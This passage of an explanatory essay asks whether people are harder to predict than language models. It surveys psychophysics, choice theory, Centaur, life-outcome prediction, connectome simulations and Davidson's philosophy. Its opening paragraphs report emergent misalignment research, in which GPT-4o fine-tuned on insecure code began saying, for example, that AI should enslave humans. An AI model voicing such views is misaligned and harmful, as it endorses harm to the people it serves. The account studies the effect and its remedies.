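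The other discovery was emergent misalignment. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues reported that they had trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without warning the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave people. The original model never did so. In a control dataset, the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. Training on this dataset did not have the same effect, so the code alone was not responsible. Like all such rates, the 20 per cent figure depends on which questions are chosen and how the answers are judged.

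Researchers surveyed before publication had not predicted the result, and explanations came later. In June 2025, researchers at OpenAI found a feature in the model's internal states that was active on text by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model give harmful answers, and weakening it in the trained model reduced such answers. They could also undo most of the damage with a few hundred harmless examples. These interventions support the explanation well, but the researchers started from behaviour that others had already observed.

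One formula covers both cases to a first approximation. If a model takes a small step to make the answer y′ to a prompt x′ more probable, the effect on another answer y to another prompt x is

change in log P(y | x) ≈ η ∇log P(y | x) · ∇log P(y′ | x′)

Simon and colleagues cite evidence that further training of language models often stays close to the range in which such approximations hold. In principle, someone with the weights could therefore have calculated beforehand whether training on a piece of insecure code would make a particular harmful answer more likely. The corresponding product in subliminal learning is a square, so its sign is known without looking at the weights. In emergent misalignment the product can be positive or negative, so one has to calculate it for a specific pair of texts, and few people would have thought to pair insecure code with a question about whether AI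 should rule over humans.

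## Mathematical theories of human behaviour

Researchers have looked for formulas for human behaviour since the nineteenth century, so we can compare a long record of attempts with the one for language models. The earliest work was on simple judgements, such as which of two weights is heavier.

### Laws of sensation

In the 1830s the German physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber found that the smallest difference people can notice is a fixed share of what they are comparing:

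ΔI = kI

Here I is the intensity of the stimulus, ΔI is the smallest increase that people notice about half the time, and k depends on the sense. If someone can just tell 102 grams from 100, k is 0.02, and at 1,000 grams they need an extra 20 grams to notice a difference.

Gustav Fechner used this law in 1860 to work out how strong a sensation feels. He assumed that every just noticeable step adds the same amount of sensation. Going up from 100 grams in steps of 2 per cent, one needs 35 steps to reach 200 grams and another 35 to reach 400. Each doubling therefore adds the same amount, which makes the sensation S a logarithm:

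S = c log(I/I₀)

where I₀ is the weakest intensity a person can detect.

In the 1950s the American psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens simply asked people to put numbers on their sensations. He concluded that their answers followed a power of the intensity:

ψ = kI^a

The exponent a is about ⅓ for the brightness of a small light in the dark, so a light has to be eight times as intense to look twice as bright. For electric shocks a is about 3.5, so doubling the current makes the shock feel about 11 times as strong. Fechner's logarithm can't fit the results for shocks, because it flattens out as the intensity rises. The weak point in his derivation was the assumption that all just noticeable steps feel equally large.

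Weber's law fails for very faint stimuli, and Stevens's exponents describe averages over many people, from which individuals can differ a good deal.

### Hull's postulates

Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, wanted a theory that covered far more than sensation. In *Principles of Behavior* (1943), where most of the experiments used rats, he set out numbered postulates about learning and motivation and meant to deduce behaviour from them as theorems. Hempel and Oppenheim soon argued that explanations should work in much the same way.

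In simplified form, the central postulates give the tendency E to make a response as

E = H × D, where H = 1 − 10^(−aN)

H is the strength of the habit after N rewarded trials, and D is the drive, for example hunger. With a = 0.03, the habit reaches 0.50 after 10 trials and 0.75 after 20. After 20 trials, a rat that is hardly hungry (D = 0.2) has a tendency to respond of 0.15, while a much hungrier rat (D = 0.6) has one of 0.30 after 10 trials. The less practised rat should therefore respond more readily, which an experimenter can check.

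Hull held that a reward strengthens a habit because it reduces a need. But rats learn to work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but provides no nourishment. In an experiment that Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik reported in 1930, rats wandered through a maze for ten days without finding food. Once food appeared, they almost immediately did as well as rats that had found food from the start, so they must have learned the maze without any reward.

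Hull added more quantities, such as one for the size of the reward, and each required new constants. Values measured in one apparatus didn't carry over to another, so the system predicted little beyond the experiments used to set its constants. After Hull died in 1952, psychologists gradually gave up trying to deduce all behaviour from one set of postulates, and many turned to smaller theories of particular tasks.

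### Luce's axiom and the two buses

One such theory, which R. Duncan Luce published in 1959, concerns how often people choose each of several options. Every option x has a positive strength v(x), and

P(x) = v(x) / Σ v(y), summed over all the options on offer

If tea has a strength of 3, coffee 2 and juice 1, people choose them 50, 33 and 17 per cent of the time. When the café runs out of juice, the shares become 60 per cent for tea and 40 for coffee. Tea is still one and a half times as popular as coffee, and Luce's axiom is that the ratio between two options never depends on what else is available. The formula has the same form as a language model's softmax if the strength v(x) is written as exp(u(x)).

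If the axiom held, someone who had measured choices between pairs could predict the shares for any set of options. The axiom fails when options resemble each other. Suppose half the commuters in a town drive and half take a red bus, and the company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. All three options have the same strength, so under the axiom each should get a third of the commuters, which means that a third of the drivers would switch to a bus. The drivers would probably keep driving, and the two buses would share the other half.

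Economists can repair this by modelling the choice in two steps, first between car and bus and then between colours. But they must already know which options people regard as alike, because the formula doesn't provide that. The same problem need not arise in a language model, despite the softmax, because mentioning a blue bus in the prompt changes the scores of all the tokens, so the ratios between their probabilities can change too.

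### Prospect theory

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, the best-known account of how people choose between gambles, in 1979. The version they gave in 1992 replaces each amount x with a value v(x) and each probability p with a weight w(p):

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and −2.25(−x)^0.88 for losses
w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61 for gains

The exponent of 0.88 means that doubling a gain less than doubles its value. The factor of 2.25 makes a loss count more than twice as much as an equal gain. The weights exaggerate small probabilities and understate large ones.

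Suppose someone can have 3 points for certain or an 80 per cent chance of 4 points. The gamble is worth 3.2 points on average, so a person who cared only about averages would take it. In prospect theory, 4 points have a value of 3.39 and a probability of 0.8 has a weight of 0.61, so the gamble has a value of about 2.06, the product of the two. The certain 3 points have a value of 2.63, so the theory predicts that people will choose them over the gamble.

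Dividing both probabilities by four gives a choice between a 25 per cent chance of 3 points and a 20 per cent chance of 4. The weights are 0.29 and 0.26 and the totals are 0.76 and 0.88, so the preference reverses. Kahneman and Tversky observed this reversal in 1979 with amounts in the thousands. Eighty per cent of the people they asked preferred the certain 3,000, but 65 per cent chose the 4,000 when both probabilities were a quarter as large. A theory that multiplies each value by the plain probability can't account for this, because dividing both probabilities by four doesn't change which total is larger. Prospect theory can, although Kahneman and Tversky designed it with such reversals in mind.

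The theory determines which option scores higher, but people make different choices, and the same person may choose differently the next day. To predict the share of choices each option gets, one can put the two values into Luce's formula with v(x) = exp(u(x)). The values 2.63 and 2.06 give the certain option 64 per cent. Multiplying both values by 2.4 before applying the formula raises this to the observed 80 per cent. This constant does the same job as the temperature of a language model.

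### Letting a network find the formula

Researchers can also let a neural network learn the pattern of choices from data. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes a competition in which fairly ordinary machine learning beat the psychological theories, with 210 pairs of gambles to learn from. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin and colleagues, 2019) argues that such methods had been limited mainly by a lack of data, since human choices are noisy and it takes many examples to learn their pattern. It introduces a collection of more than 240,000 judgements on over 13,000 problems.

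In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues trained a network on about 13,000 problems of this kind. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports that the network captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. The network independently learned prospect theory's S-shaped value curve, which is good evidence for that part of the theory. But it also valued outcomes differently depending on the context, whereas in prospect theory a gamble has the same value whatever the alternative is.

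Even a perfect theory of gambles would not cover how people learn, plan or explore. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) set out to predict people's choices in any experiment that can be described in words. They collected 160 psychological experiments, with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices, and turned each participant's session into plain text. To make their model, Centaur, they trained Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 70 billion weights, to predict what the participant did next. They used LoRA, which let them train only 0.15 per cent as many weights as the model contains.

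For participants left out of its training data, Centaur's average loss per choice was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for specialised psychological models and 0.58 for Llama before this training. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 64, 57 and 56 per cent for the choices people made. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also did well on a task with three slot machines, although none of its training experiments had exactly three. Its loss on that task was 0.42, compared with 0.98 for the specialised model and 1.10 for random guessing.

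Centaur's probabilities also helped predict how long people took to respond. Under Hick's law, response time rises linearly with the uncertainty of the choice, measured in bits, so going from two equally likely options to four should add as much time as going from four to eight. Uncertainties calculated from Centaur fitted nearly 4 million response times better than those from Llama or the specialised models.

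### Does Centaur explain anything?

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur is a model of behaviour but not of cognition, because it proposes no mechanism by which people choose. The same training could fit a model to data that have nothing to do with minds, whereas a theory of cognition rules out some possible data. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly rejects the idea that a model works like a person if it fits human behaviour well.

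A good fit may also come from a shortcut. Centaur's input includes everything a participant did earlier in the session, and someone who has pressed B ten times will probably press it again. Two studies from 2025, each covering four experiments, reported that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when the prompt was reduced to past choices or the instructions were removed.

Oh and Gobet tested this more widely. They trained 14 smaller models on the same data, then replaced what participants saw, and what happened after each choice, with generic placeholders. The models lost 75.7 per cent of what they had learned and did worse than chance, so they weren't relying on past choices alone. However, these prompts were unlike anything in training, and a model trained on them might have done better. The result therefore measures how much these models depend on the experiment's content, not how well one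 could predict people without it.

Oh and Gobet also found that a model with 0.6 billion weights could match their reproduction of Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments, if its LoRA correction had a high enough rank. Bigger models were clearly better only on unfamiliar experiments. They conclude that these models are not theories. They use the models to estimate how much of the behaviour in an experiment is predictable, so that a theorist can see how much a theory could still improve.

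Simulation is a harder test than predicting the next choice, because the model has to continue from its own choices instead of a person's. Binz and colleagues had Centaur play a slot-machine game called the horizon task this way. It averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored the less familiar machine to a similar degree. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), however, reports that Centaur struggled to reproduce the effects the task was designed to measure. Centaur also did badly on a card-sorting test outside its training data. In that test the sorting rule changes without warning, and Centaur kept to the old rule far more often than people do.

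In the original paper, Binz and colleagues already reply to the charge that Centaur explains nothing by presenting it as a tool for finding theories. In their example, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of different reliability. They gave the data to another language model, DeepSeek-R1, which generated the rule that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the best expert only if there is a tie. This rule fitted the data better than three older ones but much worse than Centaur. The researchers then looked at the choices that only Centaur predicted. In one, product A had two positive ratings and B had three, yet the participant chose A, which the best expert had recommended.

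The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, and the new formula fitted the choices as well as Centaur did. The formula is short and implies what should happen if the best expert changes his mind. They revised it after inspecting these same choices, so new participants would be a fairer test. Still, the work shows how a network can help people find an explanation they understand, even when nobody understands the network itself. The paper leaves it to future research to turn Centaur into a unified theory of cognition.

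### Predicting single lives

The Fragile Families Challenge tested predictions of life outcomes, which are very different from choices between slot machines. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the challenge, which used data from an American study of children born around 2000, with 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families up to the child's ninth year. The 160 teams could see six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families and had to predict them for the rest. The outcomes included school grades, eviction and whether the main carer had been laid off.

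The organisers scored them with

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is the true outcome, ŷᵢ the prediction and ȳ the average in the training data. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Since √0.8 is 0.89, a score of 0.2 means that the typical error was only about 11 per cent smaller than from predicting the average for every child.

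A simple model with four variables did almost as well. Three were the mother's ethnicity, education and marital status when the child was born, and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, when the child was nine. The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, and they tended to be wrong about the same families. By then, researchers had published more than 750 articles based on these data. Salganik and colleagues discuss whether the articles reflect less understanding than people thought, or a kind of understanding that doesn't require predicting individual cases.

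### Why the predictions failed

To find out what the algorithms had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, many with children whose grades were far from the best prediction. They divide the average squared error into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

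The first is irreducible error, the variation among people with identical data X, and the second is learning error. Suppose two children have the same data, and their grade averages turn out to be 3.8 and 2.2. The best single prediction is 3.0, which has a squared error of 0.64 for each child. An algorithm that predicts 2.5 has an average squared error of 0.89, of which 0.64 is irreducible error and 0.25 is learning error.

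Some of the irreducible error came from events after the age of nine. One girl's father died, her mother became depressed, and the girl dropped out of school. A boy, called Charles in the study, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75, because that term he attended his online school from the basement, where he played video games. Other causes were already present at nine but barely showed up in the data. One girl's mother sometimes threw her out of the house, but the lowest answer the girl could give about their relationship was "not very close", which she ticked.

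Such stories are persuasive partly because the ending is known. Some children lose a parent and keep up their grades, and 40 interviews can't show how often this happens. The interviews also didn't reveal a small set of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. Adding many more questions would make learning harder, since 12,942 questions allow 2¹²⁹⁴² combinations of answers even if each answer is only yes or no.

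Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling prediction error "irreducible". The error is irreducible only with the data at hand, and better measurements could make some of it predictable. They think nobody can know how close a prediction is to the true limit.

Researchers can at least estimate part of that limit for births. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. The contest used two data sets, a survey of 1,382 people and official registers covering the whole population of that age, about 6 million. The best model for the survey found 66 per cent of the people who had a child, and 91 per cent of those it picked had one. For the best model for the registers, the figures were 64 and 55 per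 cent.

The usual score for such predictions, F1, combines the two rates P and R as 2PR/(P + R), which gives 0.76 for the survey and 0.59 for the registers. Births were more common in the survey sample, which raises its score, but after adjusting for this, the survey model still did no worse than the register model. This is probably because the survey asked people whether they intended to have a child. Predictions from that answer alone had an F1 of 0.64, which most of the survey models failed to beat. A transformer trained on life histories and a language model given the same histories in words did no better on the registers than older methods.

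Even someone who knew everyone's plans for having children would make mistakes in predicting births. A couple with a 5 per cent chance of conceiving each month has a 29 per cent chance of not having conceived after two years (0.95²⁴). Sivak and colleagues simulated this uncertainty, along with miscarriages and failed contraception, and found that the best possible F1 for the survey was between 0.86 and 0.94. Their estimate treats differences in fertility between people of the same age as chance, though a medical test might reveal some of them. The actual predictions scored well below even this estimate.

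### What is predictable about people

The formulas that work best for people predict averages, such as how bright a light looks or what share of a group will take a gamble. Models like Centaur can also predict a single person's next choice fairly well, but usually from a record of that person doing the same task moments earlier. The algorithms that predicted grades had to do so six years in advance.

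Averages are easier to predict because much of the uncertainty about individuals cancels out. If each of a million people independently has a 15 per cent chance of having a child, nobody can say who will, but the total will almost certainly be between 149,000 and 151,000. The calculation assumes that the 15 per cent is right. A recession or a new housing policy can change everyone's chances at once, and counting more people doesn't cancel the resulting error.

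## Are people harder to derive than language models?

Dullien writes on ADD / XOR / ROL that it is trivial to calculate the probability that a language model produces a given text, but that he "cannot begin" to do this for a person. He says human thought involves huge numbers of neurons, a complicated mixture of hormones and a constant flood of input, all shaped by hundreds of millions of years of selection, and that we understand almost nothing about it.

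This could be a claim about present knowledge, which better neuroscience might make false, or a claim that no amount of knowledge would be enough. Dullien's reasons support only the first.

### Putting a probability on a person's words

Even that claim is too strong, because researchers have put probabilities on human writing for decades. *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, a 1951 paper by the mathematician Claude Shannon, describes an experiment in which a reader guessed each letter of an unfamiliar passage in turn, trying again until he got it right. Spaces counted as letters. In a passage of 102 characters, the reader got 79 right at the first attempt and needed more than five guesses for only 8.

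Shannon used such counts to set limits on the entropy of English, which is the average uncertainty about the next letter, measured in bits. Suppose a reader's first guess is right 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise the second guess is always right. Every letter might be an 80–20 choice, which gives 0.72 bits per letter. Or 60 per cent of the letters might be certain and the rest a coin toss between two, which also makes 80 per cent of first guesses right (60 plus half of 40) but gives only 0.4 bits. The counts are the same in both cases, so they show only that the entropy lies between 0.4 and 0.72 bits.

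Shannon estimated that each letter of English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information for a reader who knows the previous 100 letters. If all 27 characters (the 26 letters and the space) were equally likely, each would carry 4.75 bits. At one bit per letter, a typical letter has a probability of one half, and a particular sentence of 50 letters has a probability of about one in 10¹⁵.

Language models calculate such probabilities for any text. According to the original formula for its loss, Chinchilla gives the next token of ordinary text a typical probability of 14 per cent, or 2.8 bits per token. At about four characters per token, that is 0.7 bits per character, which is within Shannon's range, although his texts had no punctuation and came from different sources from Chinchilla's.

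These figures describe writing in general, but Dullien asks about a particular person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to predict the answers of 1,052 individual American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each participant for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants then filled in the General Social Survey, a standard questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family, and played games for real money. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again.

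The current version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for most of the simulations. The model read what a participant had said and then predicted survey answers that it had not seen:

| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts such as age and race | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
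| The same, with an open model trained on other participants | 75.2% |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Given a person's interview and other survey answers, Claude closed two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of always choosing the most common answer and people's own consistency. Part of this was easy, because the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring it in another four in ten. People's choices with money are evidently harder to predict than their answers about themselves. In the games, none of Claude's simulations came closer to people's choices than predicting the average choice did. The simulated people also acted more as if they were trying to maximise their earnings than the real people did.

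For 200 participants, Park and colleagues also had the model state a probability for every possible answer, which makes it possible to begin doing what Dullien describes. But like Centaur, which learned from people's past choices, the model derives nothing from how a person is built. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to interview it for two hours and have a second model predict its answers without access to its weights.

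A predicted probability is also harder to check for a person than for a model. If someone predicts 1,000 answers from people and gives each a probability of 70 per cent, about 700 of the predictions should turn out right. This tests the predictions as a group, but it can't confirm the figure for any single answer. Running a model on the text gives the exact figure, while asking a person gives one answer and no probabilities.

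### Differences in access

Researchers who study a language model from the inside have several advantages over those who study people:

- They have the exact equations. Neuroscientists have approximate equations for a neuron, with many unknown constants.
- They can record every internal value. Nobody can record every neuron in a person's brain.
- They can run the model again from exactly the same state. People remember the last time, and their mood changes. When Park's participants changed about one answer in five, nobody could say how many had changed their minds and how many had ticked a box almost at random.
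- They can change any weight or internal value, see what happens and change it back. Most such experiments on people would be impossible or wrong.
- They can make perfect copies.

Shannon described a thought experiment that required a perfect copy of a person. A reader guesses a passage letter by letter, and a dash replaces each letter he guesses correctly. An identical twin who makes the same guesses can recover the full text, because each dash confirms his guess and each remaining letter corrects it. Shannon pointed out that the twin would have to be "mathematically, not just biologically identical". A second copy of a language model can do what the twin does, provided both computers round numbers in the same way.

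In principle, one could do without the twin by asking the reader beforehand what he would guess after every possible piece of text. For pieces of 100 characters, this would take 27¹⁰⁰ questions, or about 10¹⁴³.

### Complete access to a microprocessor

Complete access still doesn't guarantee understanding. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers such as the Apple I. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 main transistors were connected. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which Jonas and Kording treated as three kinds of animal behaviour.

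Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording therefore disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Nothing changed for 1,565 transistors, 1,560 were necessary for all three games, and 186 were necessary for only one. The transistors carry out simple steps such as adding two binary digits, and one game happened to need some steps that the others didn't. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from these results that the chip contains special Donkey Kong transistors, though someone who had never heard of computers might do so.

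The researchers also sorted transistors by their connections and looked for patterns in their activity. These methods found real structure, but they did not reveal what electrical engineering students learn about the chip, which is that it repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, using parts such as an adder, which is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

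A brain differs from a chip in many ways, and Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely. They blame the methods rather than the chip. They say the experiments would have meant more if they had controlled which instructions the chip was carrying out, or had known to look for adders. Interpretability researchers have sometimes had both advantages. The network that learned modular addition had only one task, and Nanda and colleagues could recognise its algorithm because they knew the identities for sines and cosines. Replacing the pattern for France with the one for Poland is also a better test than disabling a transistor, because the hypothesis predicts a particular new answer, not just a failure.

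### From wiring to behaviour in worms and flies

Neuroscientists who want to derive behaviour first need the equations, which they don't have. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and its wiring has been known for decades. If wiring were enough, researchers should be able to use it to work out how a signal spreads from one neuron to the others.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) stimulated head neurons one at a time in 113 worms and recorded how the others responded. The worms' neurons respond to a pulse of light and glow more brightly when active. The recordings covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all pairs in the head. The researchers then compared the responses with a simulation based on the wiring between the neurons.

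Pairs for which the simulation predicted a large response tended to respond more strongly, but the overall agreement was poor. Even after the researchers scaled the predictions to fit as well as possible, R² was below zero, which is worse than predicting the average for every pair. Choosing the strength and sign of each connection to fit the measurements improved the agreement, but it remained poor.

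One reason is that a wiring diagram doesn't always show whether a connection excites or inhibits. The neuron AFD, for example, has the chemistry to inhibit its neighbour AIY but excites it by releasing another substance. Neurons also communicate without wires, by releasing small proteins called neuropeptides that drift to other cells. In mutant worms that lack much of this signalling, the wiring predicted the responses better, though still badly. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* gives a draft map of these wireless connections, so researchers can partly account for them.

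The experiment was limited because the worms could not move around, the same stimulus often had different effects on different occasions, and the simulation relied on simplifying assumptions about how neurons behave over time. A more realistic simulation might do better with the same wiring. Still, having a wiring diagram is rather like knowing a language model's architecture with only rough hints about its weights.

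For some behaviour of the fruit fly, rough hints are enough. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated its brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. As Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains, they gave every neuron the same electrical properties. If V is a neuron's voltage above its resting level, then between incoming signals it leaks away according to

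dV/dt = −V/τ

where τ sets how fast. Each signal from another neuron changes V by s × n × c. Here s is +1 for an exciting connection and −1 for an inhibiting one, n is the number of contacts between the two neurons, and c is a single constant for the whole brain, which the researchers found by trial and error. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a signal of its own and starts again. Suppose c is 0.3 millivolts and the threshold is 7. A signal through ten contacts adds 3 millivolts, so three such signals in quick succession make the next neuron fire.

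Shiu and colleagues activated the sugar-sensing neurons in this simulation. According to their paper, quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, this accurately predicted which neurons respond to tastes and are necessary for a fly to begin feeding. The prediction came from how the brain is built, with very little fitting. But Mineault notes that wiring varies little between flies and determines much of what their neurons do, while learning matters more in the cortex of mammals. The method may therefore work less well for people.

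In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this brain model to a simulated body and released a video in which the fly walks towards food, stops to clean itself and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company wants to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years, and eventually a human one.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is more cautious and describes many shortcuts. More than 1,000 neurons carry commands from a fly's brain to its body, but the simulation uses only a few, like a steering wheel and an accelerator. Separate programs, trained to imitate real flies, turn these commands into leg movements, and the team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects them. What the simulated fly sees has almost no effect on what it does. Hunger, hormones and learning are largely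 missing. The company says the work does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does.

Lifelike movement is weak evidence for the brain model, because training can produce it. Two weeks after Eon's announcement, the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team posted a study in which they connected a simulated worm's brain to a simulated fly's body. The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* reports that the worm's brain could also control the fly after training. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* focuses instead on whether Eon's simulation reproduces known activity inside the brain, such as that of the ring of neurons a fly uses as a compass. This would be a better test because the programs that move the legs could not produce that activity.

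A newer wiring diagram, of a male fly, includes the nerve cord that links brain and body. After its release, people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games such as Beat Saber. According to Mineault, the creator of the Beat Saber video said the simulation was trained on one song and could not play others. Mineault thinks a complete loop from the senses to movement, with the wiring intact, is an unsolved research problem.

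Dullien is therefore right if he means that nobody can calculate what a person will say from how the person is built. Nobody can yet calculate even a fly's movements this way, except in simple cases. Someone with a complete function for a human brain would still need a shortcut to find out what the person does in general, as is the case with language models.

### Davidson and strict laws

Some philosophers think that part of the difficulty would remain even if neuroscientists knew everything about the brain. In "Mental Events" (1970), Donald Davidson argued that there can be no strict laws linking the mental and the physical. A strict law has no exceptions and needs no phrase such as "other things being equal". He began with three claims that seem to contradict each other:

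1. Mental events cause physical events and the other way round. For example, a woman's decision to vote yes makes her arm go up.
2. Where one event causes another, a strict law covers them.
3. No strict law predicts or explains mental events.

Davidson's solution is that every mental event is also a physical event, and that the strict law covers it only when it is described in physical terms. Similarly, a storm reported in Monday's newspaper might cause a flood reported in Tuesday's. Physics may have laws that connect the storm with the flood, but no law connects events reported in Monday's newspaper with events reported in Tuesday's.

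Davidson bases the third claim on how we attribute beliefs and desires. Suppose we think a man believes it is raining and wants to stay dry, but he leaves his umbrella at home. We might decide that he hasn't looked outside, or that he doesn't mind getting wet. Our explanation has to fit the rest of what he thinks and does, and make him reasonably rational overall. We don't revise a measurement of a neuron's voltage because another value would be more rational. Davidson concludes that no exceptionless law can connect mental and physical descriptions, because we judge them by different standards.

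Davidson held that two people who are physically identical must also be mentally identical, and his argument would still allow a physicist to calculate every sound a person will make. It excludes only a strict law for inferring from the state of a person's neurons that they believe it is raining.

Different standards for attributing beliefs and describing neurons probably don't rule out even a connection that holds every time. People judged heat by touch and by thermometer long before anyone explained it by the motion of molecules, and the difference in standards didn't prevent heat from being connected to that motion. Davidson would answer that the standards for heat can be adjusted to fit the physics, whereas giving up the standard of rationality would mean no longer talking about beliefs. But he would still need to show that no pattern of neurons could match our best attributions of belief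 every time.

Strict laws are also rare outside physics. Geologists and biologists manage without them, and rough regularities such as those described by prospect theory can still predict people's choices. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised a separate objection, that if events cause other events only through strict physical laws, the fact that an event is a desire seems to make no difference to what happens. Davidson replied that events cause other events however we describe them. Many philosophers think this doesn't answer the objection, because they want to know whether an event's being a desire affects what it causes.

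The argument would apply equally to a language model that has beliefs in Davidson's sense. Researchers might find an internal pattern that is present whenever a chatbot seems to believe a statement. If the pattern for "Paris is the capital of France" were then present while the chatbot consistently answered, planned and argued as if the capital were Lyon, the researchers would have to decide whether it believes something false or says what it doesn't believe. They would look at everything else it does, and they would still face that choice if they had all the weights. In "The Material Mind" (1973), Davidson imagined an artificial man whose builders understood his physical workings completely, and argued that this knowledge would not by itself give them a theory of his mind.

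One can avoid the argument by defining "belief" as the presence of the pattern. The law then has no exceptions by definition, but "belief" no longer means what it means for people. If Dullien is right that words like "belief" don't apply to functions, the argument doesn't apply to models. Either way, the argument gives no reason to think that a person's text is harder to derive than a model's.

### Can anyone copy a person?

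Showing that nobody could ever put a probability on a person's words would require a different kind of argument. Scott Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) examines the possibility of what he calls Knightian freedom, a physical unpredictability that goes beyond probabilities. Nobody can say when a particular radioactive atom will decay, but physicists can calculate the probability that it will decay within an hour. An event with Knightian freedom would not have even a known probability.

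One of the ideas he discusses is the no-cloning theorem, which states that no machine can copy every unknown quantum state. Suppose a machine turns the state A into two copies, AA, and B into BB. The laws of quantum mechanics are linear, so if it receives the combination (A + B)/√2, it must produce

(AA + BB)/√2

But two copies of the combination would be

(A + B)(A + B)/2 = (AA + AB + BA + BB)/2

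These are different states, so the machine fails. If a person's decisions depended on such states, nobody could make the perfect twin that Shannon imagined, or learn everything needed to predict the person. Aaronson considers whether freedom could come from the universe's boundary conditions, such as its initial state, without any change to the laws of physics. He says he remains sceptical of the view.

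There is no good evidence that human decisions work this way. The brain is warm and wet, which destroys most delicate quantum states very quickly, and neurons may depend only on quantities that one could in principle measure and copy well enough. Small quantum events might still determine whether a neuron fires when it is close to firing. But unless some aspect of those events has no calculable probability, they only add ordinary chance, like a language model's token sampling.

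Predicting a person also doesn't require a perfect copy of them. Park's participants disagreed with their own earlier answers about a fifth of the time, so a nearly identical copy might predict their answers as well as their own earlier answers did. Aaronson's suggestion could be true of a few finely balanced decisions, and we could still assign accurate probabilities to nearly everything people say.

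If this is true, people would differ in principle from ordinary language models, whose weights anyone with access can copy exactly. But an engineer could use the same kind of unpredictable physical source to choose a chatbot's tokens. Nobody could then give an exact probability for the chatbot's next sentence either, even with all of its weights.
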